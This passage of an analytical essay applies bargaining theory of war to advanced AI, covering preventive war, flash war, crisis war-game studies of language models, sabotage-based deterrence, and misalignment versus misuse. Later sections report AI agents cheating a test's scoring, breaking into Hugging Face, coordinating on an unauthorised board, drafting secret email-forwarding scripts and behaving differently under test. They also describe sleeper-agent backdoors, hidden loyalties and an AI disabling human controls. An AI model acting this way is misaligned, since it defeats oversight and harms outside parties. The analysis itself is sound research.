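Fearon's third explanation is that some stakes are *indivisible*, such as which prince sits on the throne of Spain. He found this less convincing, since rivals can usually offer compensation, take turns or draw lots. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. War is a lottery that also destroys things, so both sides would do better with a harmless lottery at the same odds, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. A race to superintelligence has the same problem. Only one state can get there first, but it could share the benefits if its rivals had some way to hold it to a promise to do so.

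AI makes private information harder to deal with, because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. Rendall and colleagues add that even the developers' own tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win. Demonstrations help less than they do with conventional weapons. A government can parade its tanks and still use them afterwards, but if it reveals a flaw that lets it switch off a rival's radar, the rival will repair the flaw.

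### A deal that nobody can enforce

Powell and Fearon both show how a commitment problem can cause war when power is shifting. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed region. Each state values a period at 0.9 times the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. One state is in decline but would still have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today. The winner would take all the later benefits, and the war would cost each side 0.1 per period. For the declining state:

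> value of fighting now = (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0

The rising state wants to avoid this war. The most it can give in the first period is the entire benefit, worth 1. After that it will be stronger, and it will offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.2, fighting later would be worth (0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, so:

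> best peaceful offer = 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9

The declining state does better by attacking at once. If its chance of winning will instead fall only to 0.45, fighting later would be worth 3.5 and the peaceful offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so the state stays at peace. It does better by attacking only if its future chance is below about 0.43.

The war leaves each side with 4, whereas an equal division for ever would give each 5. The rising state would promise an equal division to avoid the attack, but the declining state knows that once its rival is strong, it can demand nine tenths of the benefits in every period. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, the United States had reason to fear the bargaining power of an Iraq that dominated the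 oil market, though not an Iraqi invasion of America.

The example assumes that both states know all the numbers, that the shift happens in a single step and that one war would settle the matter permanently. It also assumes that the rising state takes everything it can once it is strong, whereas Powell's method allows it to be more generous. With a 0.8 chance of winning, the rising state could get 7 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. That leaves 3 for the declining state and raises the best credible offer to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is still below 4. A fall in the declining state's chance of winning to 0.2 therefore leads to war under either assumption. If its chance falls to between about 0.23 and 0.43, the outcome depends on how generous it expects its rival to be.

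The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.2 were spread equally over six periods, the declining state would never have a reason to attack, because each period's concessions would make up for the next small loss of power. An AI system that improved a country's military over thirty years would therefore be less dangerous in this respect than one that made the same improvement in a year.

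A more destructive war can also remove the incentive to attack. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.4 per period instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth only 1.0. A single period of full concessions would be worth as much, so even the steepest decline in power would not be a reason to attack. Nuclear weapons may have had this effect on the great powers.

### Preventive war over AI

An attack like the declining state's is a *preventive war*. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. AI could shift power unusually far and fast, especially if AI systems speed up the development of better ones. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence.

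*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to end their independence. It gives two reasons why a promise might fail. First, penalties that look large today may look small to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Second, the government that makes the promise may be replaced, or its aims may change once domination becomes easy. A public pledge is normally more credible because leaders lose face when they break it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries could hardly retaliate against a state that had become unbeatable.

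Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure what will happen. The rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If it gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, it would put the danger at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it might need to last only until the rival caught up.

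Uncertainty can also make a rival more suspicious. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a Google-owned company, as an extension of American state power. A rival could therefore see a company's commercial success as a government's military plan.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, identifies the variables that influence the risk, to show how it depends on the way AI develops.

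Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials who regard it as science fiction won't start a war over it. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to risk nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

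The worked example supports both sides of this dispute. When the war cost is high, a state accepts decline because a bad peace is better than ruin. But this assumes that the worst peace has a value of zero. A government that expected its country to be destroyed once it fell behind would give that future a negative value, and would prefer to fight even at a war cost of 0.4. The risk of war may therefore depend more on how much a leading state frightens its rivals than on how far ahead it is.

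Taiwan adds another danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Powell discusses disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967, in which a state that gives way is weaker in the next dispute. He shows that this leads to war only if a concession causes a sudden jump in power. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Control of Taiwan's chip factories might not have so large an effect, since they depend on foreign equipment and might not survive an invasion.

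### Striking first

A state may also attack to gain the advantage of moving first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't restrain them, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

In the earlier example of the disputed territory, the odds were even and the war cost was 0.1. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 0.55, each side needs at least 45% of the territory to accept peace, so a deal is still possible. If striking first raises it to 0.65, each side needs at least 55%, and no split can satisfy both. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating when it could attack gives its rival the chance to attack first.

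Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views of its value, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks the advantage mattered because it left less room for a settlement, so a few steps towards mobilisation were enough to commit both sides.

One fear is that AI could let a nuclear first strike prevent any retaliation. It might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build a shield that stops the few missiles that survive. Fearon rejects this in a chapter on AGI in the Perry World House collection, written thirty years after his original article. He argues that a state preparing to disarm a nuclear rival could never test its plan under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside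 networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. He thinks even a state with a huge economic and military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or to turn a society against itself.

To destroy all of a country's hidden warheads, an attacker must be almost certain of destroying each one. Suppose the country has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. But the chances may not be independent, because a cyberattack on the system that transmits launch orders could disable many warheads at once. This is why the precautions that Fearon lists, such as disconnected computers, matter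 so much.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting how humans could defeat them. This is a reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that any particular way of disarming a nuclear power would work.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments could act on a mistaken fear, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the collection. A government that believed its missiles were about to become useless might put them on higher alert, authorize more officers to launch them or let a machine decide whether to launch. Each step would make retaliation more certain but also an accidental launch more likely.

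### Flash war

In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An automated system that didn't take this into account might have treated the warning as real.

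A *flash war* is a conflict that machines escalate faster than people can manage. Dafoe takes the term from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall.

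A military version could begin with a patrol drone that misidentifies a rival's manoeuvre as an attack and fires. The rival's defences fire back, and systems on both sides classify the exchange as the start of a larger attack. Each machine may be following its instructions correctly. By the time a minister is on the telephone, dozens of people may be dead and both governments may feel they have to respond. Rival armies have no common authority that could order a pause, as stock exchanges can when their rules call for a halt in trading.

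In bargaining theory terms, speed leaves governments less time to find a settlement, even if one exists. It also increases the pressure to strike first, because a state that waits to confirm an attack may lose the weapons it would have used. Kempkey and colleagues include shorter decision times among the variables that recur across their pathways to catastrophe.

Several governments have pledged that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep this pledge. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand", which could help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and weaker states that are losing ground might want something similar. Such a system can reduce the pressure on leaders to launch at the first warning, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they are killed. But the system may register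 an attack that hasn't happened.

Rendall and colleagues accept that AI systems might also make better decisions than frightened people, but they note that an enemy could manipulate these systems and that officials could trust them too much. They also cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who argues that an AI programmed to treat leaders as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

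### Language models in crisis games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera et al., 2024) tested how five language models behave in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested the models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

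All five models tended to escalate, even when the scenario began calmly, and they often built up arms in response to one another. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better.

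*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models were given the same crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model was used and how the researchers set up the task. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

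In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models often tried to deceive each other by announcing one intention and acting on another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way to its opponent or withdrew. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance.

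GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much more readily as a deadline approached. This fits the concern that short decision times make war more likely, although a deadline in a game is different from a missile warning.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about the probability of nuclear war, because Payne designed the games around severe crises and offered nuclear weapons as one option on a graded scale. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the exercise as fiction. The study also covered only 21 games and three models, and small changes in the instructions might have produced different results. It is better evidence that models which behave politely in ordinary use don't necessarily share the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons that leaders have shown since 1945. That matters if armies use such models as advisers, even when a person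 makes the final decision.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to keep the balance of power stable. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position.

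The idea addresses the commitment problem. If rivals can stop a leading state from gaining a decisive advantage, that state doesn't have to make a believable promise about how it would use one. In the worked example, the declining state would lose its reason for war if sabotage kept its chance of winning above about 0.43, so sabotage could work even if it only slowed the rival.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which builds on a critique its author wrote with two colleagues at the research institute RAND, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war. AI systems also improve gradually, so there is no clear event, like a missile launch, to show when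 to attack. A government might wait for proof until it was too late, or act early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

Mueller adds that a state may not be able to tell who carried out a cyberattack, an assassination or an act of sabotage. This makes covert sabotage attractive and hard to deter by threatening retaliation. A government whose training run failed for ordinary technical reasons might wrongly blame a rival. The threat of sabotage would also give each state a reason to hide and protect its data centres, which would make its rivals even less certain about its progress.

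Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that sabotage can delay one project without destroying a whole industry, and that a small cyberattack is much less dangerous than a war. This is a good defence of the early steps, at least if the target cannot quickly repair the damage. The plan becomes dangerous when those steps fail, because the sabotaging state must either bomb a nuclear-armed country or accept the shift in power it had threatened to prevent.

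*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military capabilities. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival to prevent it.

### Would a faster and more open race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI could make war less likely. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or what they would tolerate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period if governments could observe each other's progress through published tests, records of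 computing power and similar signs.

Kreps expects governments to use AGI, once it exists, to foresee the consequences of their actions. A system might warn a president that the other side would see a naval blockade as preparation for an invasion, or estimate how sanctions would affect the economy of the country imposing them. Rival states could agree on common methods for such simulations without sharing their secret models. If their forecasts were similar, the states would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps acknowledges that AI systems can make errors and reinforce their users' false assumptions.

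Kreps's argument depends on openness and speed going together, but a race tends to discourage openness. She recognises that a state that reveals its progress may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival stays silent. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself causes instability, because competing developers neglect safety and security. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to outperform people at almost every valuable computer task by the end of 2027.

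In bargaining theory, better information can prevent a war caused by two sides overestimating their strength, but it can't make a rising state keep its promises. In the worked example, both states know everything, and they fight because both foresee the same shift in power. An AI system that accurately forecast the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would give the declining state a reason to attack that it might not otherwise have had.

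Powell finds a similar problem in the 1930s. Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became convinced that no concessions it was willing to make would satisfy him. Greater openness about AI is most likely to prevent war when governments are exaggerating a rival's progress. If the rival really is about to gain a decisive advantage, openness could make war come sooner.

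## How misaligned AI, and aligned AI in the wrong hands, feed other catastrophes

The declining state in the worked example fears AI that does exactly what its rival wants. Misaligned AI can also lead to war or help someone seize power, even if no system is capable enough to take control from humanity as a whole. Solving misalignment would block some paths to war or a seizure of power, but a perfectly obedient system would make others easier.

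### Bad advice in a crisis

A misaligned military AI could help start a war even if it only gives advice. Suppose a developer trains an AI adviser on officers' ratings of its plans, and the officers tend to prefer decisive plans to cautious ones. The system may learn to recommend whatever looks decisive. In a crisis, it might leave a slow diplomatic option out of its summary, and even a president who made every decision personally would then be choosing from a slanted list.

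*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight language models on 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, varying which country the model advised and how the question described the danger. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those GLM answers were threats rather than strikes.

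Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. This may be reasonable, since a weak state may have more reason to threaten nuclear war, and the study cannot show which answers were right. The models' inconsistency is more worrying. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. This is evidence against a settled aim of starting wars, but it also means that a general who asks once may receive advice that depends partly on chance.

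Payne's crisis games also show how an unintended action can look deliberate to an enemy. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and told only that model that the change was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a severe but less violent action. An army whose AI system attacked against orders would face the same problem, because its enemy would not know that the attack was unintended.

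None of these models clearly disobeyed anyone. Payne's models had to lead a state through a crisis, and they tried to win. The studies are better evidence of poor judgement under ordinary instructions than of misaligned aims. The tendency to escalate may be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports much less escalation in an earlier war game after two simple changes that users could make.

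### Systems that gain from human conflict

A misaligned AI system that could not defeat a united humanity might do better against a divided one. Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI system could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Governments with little to lose would be most likely to accept.

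Such an offer could break up an agreement to restrain AI. In the assurance game described earlier, joint restraint is worth 5 to each state and racing alone is worth 3. If the system's help added more than 2 to the value of racing alone, each state would prefer to break the agreement even if it trusted its rival completely.

The offer has its own commitment problem, because nothing would make the system keep its promise once it no longer needed the government. A cautious government should therefore refuse, but one that was about to lose a war might accept. War could destroy the data centres and power stations that the system runs on, so conflict would not always be in its interest. This route requires a system that can make long-term plans and hide them, and nobody has observed an AI system manipulating governments in this way.

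Rendall and colleagues also apply the logic of striking first to people and AI. People who distrust a system may want to shut it down before it becomes too strong. A system that could foresee this would have reason to disable their controls over it first, even if both sides could have gained from cooperating.

### Fear of AI that nobody controls

A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it expects the rival to lose control of it. Unlike fear of the rival's power, this fear would be just as strong if the rival's intentions were friendly.

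Suppose loss of control would destroy everything a country values, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and an attack would halve the chance of loss of control. A government that puts this chance at 50% can expect to keep 50% of what it values if it waits, and 60% (0.75 × 0.8) if it attacks. Attacking is better whenever the government puts the chance above one third. If war would destroy half of what the country values, the threshold rises to two thirds. The rival may put the chance at only 5% and not understand why anyone would go to war over it.

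Better information helps more here than in a dispute over shifting power, because evidence that an AI system is escaping control gives both governments a reason to stop it. But getting a government to share that evidence is difficult. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl accident until radiation had reached Sweden, and a government that had lost control of an AI system might be just as reluctant to admit it.

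Rendall and colleagues point out that officials' disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, but also makes them less likely to guard against rogue AI. Convincing officials of the danger could therefore increase the risk of war unless governments also have a peaceful way to respond to it.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if it secretly serves one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. For example, an engineer might train the software for an army's drones to obey a particular general when it receives a secret signal. The software would be misaligned with the army but aligned with the general. The general would need fewer accomplices than in an ordinary coup, so fewer people could betray the plot.

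Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers put it there deliberately, as a conspirator would.

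Inspectors have some chance of finding an AI system's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. A government that buys an AI system without seeing how the developer trained it is in a similar position to the fourth team.

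### Why an obedient system is also dangerous

Alignment in the narrow sense would stop an AI system from defying the person it works for, but it would not stop that person from starting a war or a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. With AI systems that reliably obeyed orders, the hardliners would not have needed the officers to agree.

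Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* examines catastrophes in which AI systems do not act against their operators. He considers war the biggest of these threats, with high severity and moderate plausibility, and rates a stable, expansionist totalitarian state as less plausible. He says his scores come from intuition. He also cites an earlier survey in which researchers gave about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and other scenarios without an AI takeover, though their median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7.

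### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that making AGI more aligned tends to reduce the risk of catastrophe from misalignment but increase the risk from misuse. They begin with misaligned AGI that is capable enough to dominate humanity. Such a system would have a reason to take power and resources from people because these are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*.

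Alignment makes deliberate misuse of AGI practical. The owners of an aligned AGI can direct it, and they may want power for themselves. To run a secret police force with AI, for example, they would need a system that follows their instructions over many steps instead of pursuing other goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not claim that the trade-off is logically unavoidable. They define alignment as agreement between an AI system's goals and those of some group, such as its designers, its users or all of humanity. Misuse threatens people outside that group, and nobody is outside it if it includes everyone whose interests matter morally.

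Alignment can also be partial. A system might obey well enough to help a terrorist once but not well enough to remain under control, which would combine the dangers of misuse and misalignment. A system with *static* alignment shares the goals its owner has today, while one with *dynamic* alignment keeps up as those goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a dictator, who has to adjust plans when opponents react. Static alignment limits this kind of misuse, but the system becomes misaligned when its owner's goals change.

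The trade-off looks harder to escape with current methods. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can make the models more helpful and teach them to refuse dangerous requests. But a designer can use the same method to instil different goals, and a small amount of further training can undo a refusal. Safety researchers also want systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct their goals, but anyone who seizes control of a corrigible system can change its goals too. A system that resisted such changes would be harder to misuse but also harder to repair.

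Alignment research could still reduce the overall risk of catastrophe, even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose better alignment cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 5%. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 10.9% to 6.9%. In this example, alignment would increase the overall risk only if it raised the misuse risk above about 9%. Nobody knows the real figures, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their conclusion is speculative and rests on only a few techniques.

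Misaligned AI may also offer less protection from misuse than their argument suggests. A leader who couldn't tell that a system was misaligned might give it command of the police and the army. The leader's attempt to become a dictator might then fail but leave the AI system in charge.

### Aligning AI to the law, or to many people

One reply is that developers don't have to build AI that obeys a single person. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that AI agents refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. It calls a loyal agent that ignores the law an "AI henchman". Law-following drones would refuse a president's order to arrest the supreme court, as honest officers would.

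An AI system that follows the law protects people only as well as the law does. In March 1933, the German parliament passed an act that allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament's approval. After that, a law-following system would have carried out many of the regime's orders. Laws are also unclear in situations where a coup is likely, such as a disputed election, so someone would have to decide whose interpretation the system followed.

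Developers could instead align AI with a large group of people, which would leave fewer people unprotected. But people disagree, so somebody has to choose how to combine their wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a more practical problem, which is that anyone with enough access can retrain a system to serve a different group, and a dictator or a company could force its designers to do so. Alignment to the law or to many people therefore protects the public only while no small group can secretly change the system.

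### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Until 2026, most evidence of misaligned behaviour came from laboratory tests. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that, according to a lawsuit by the state of California, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

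Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of their findings that the AI agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

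In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader points out that one of the agents recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

More cases followed:

- In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. One tried to trick a person into running harmful software, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.
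- In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two as critical but had taken months to discover them, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.
- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them.

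Estimates of the total vary widely. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. A September Axios article, which Parekh (2026) quotes in his newsletter *AI*, said OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these may turn out to be trivial, so the larger number is a poor measure of harm, but it suggests that unexpected behaviour is common enough to make checking every case difficult.

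The investigators had limited access and depended on OpenAI for what they saw. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to some of its models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research, one of the three, will look for signs of sabotage, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

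### How developers assess the risk

In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, persistent models and interaction between agents. OpenAI says it is uncertain what led to the email scripts, but believes that training models to resist malicious instructions may have caused the behaviour. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, described earlier, shows that it considered the problem serious enough to delay a product.

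In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* of October 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might take misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible". It based this judgement partly on evidence that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

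Both Anthropic assessments were made before the summer's incidents and covered models that newer ones have since surpassed. As models become more capable, the argument that they are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker, so the case for safety depends more on monitoring and on evidence about the models' goals. Developers also have a commercial interest in reassuring conclusions, so METR's review adds more credibility than a company's own assessment could.

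### What the incidents do not establish

Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. By the definition used here, these were temporary failures of control over particular systems rather than loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its agents and Hugging Face recovered.

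Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. The July attack shows that agents can coordinate without permission, leave a test environment and harm an outside company before their developer notices. A takeover would also require the agents to keep a dangerous aim outside the test, survive attempts to shut them down and gain control of things people cannot do without. The attack provides little evidence of any of these.

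A sceptic can read the incidents as a security failure. OpenAI gave agents a hacking test and did not isolate them properly, so hacking was to be expected. Programs have long found unintended ways to score well, and the agents' attention to the scoring system fits that pattern better than a desire for power. Philosophers have also challenged the wider theory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that extreme power may be no more useful for most goals than moderate power, especially given what it takes to acquire it. Another objection is that AI systems may follow situation-specific habits without pursuing any single goal, which is consistent with the inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues recorded.

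Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently capable system might easily acquire extreme power, and that training could also instil dangerous habits. They accept that neither reply settles the matter. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, criticises research on scheming AI for relying on anecdotes and reading human motives into a model's words. It compares this research to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. The criticism applies to confident claims about why the Hugging Face agents acted as they did, but not to the evidence that they broke in.

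The security explanation is less reassuring about war than about a takeover. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An agent pursuing only a high score could still cause an international crisis by breaking into a foreign military network. The damage would come from the other government's reaction, so the agent would not need a lasting aim or any ability to resist shutdown.

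More testing may not settle the dispute about catastrophic misalignment. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, among other work, as evidence that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a model that recognises an artificial test may treat it as a game.

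## How AI could make totalitarian rule last, and what war has to do with it

A dictator who relied on AI would have to trust systems that may behave well only when someone is testing them. Dictators have always had a similar problem with people. Generals plot against them, successors abandon their policies and officials stop believing in the regime. Such failures helped to soften or end some of the harshest regimes of the twentieth century, and AI that reliably did what a ruler wanted could prevent many of these failures.

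### What ended earlier regimes

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and China moved from totalitarian to merely authoritarian rule soon after Mao's death in 1976.

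Caplan thinks luck played a large part. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and he sees no serious opposition to Hitler inside Germany, although army officers tried to kill Hitler in 1944. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions starved. In Caplan's view, their successors could have continued the same policies but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

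Succession was therefore the weak point, because no totalitarian party found a dependable way to choose leaders as ruthless as its founders. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985 when few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left, began moderate reforms that he lost control of. Caplan argues that such leaders could rise because senior officials had lost faith in the system, mainly by comparing it with freer countries. News leaked in that foreigners were richer and happier, and officials who travelled abroad saw it for themselves.

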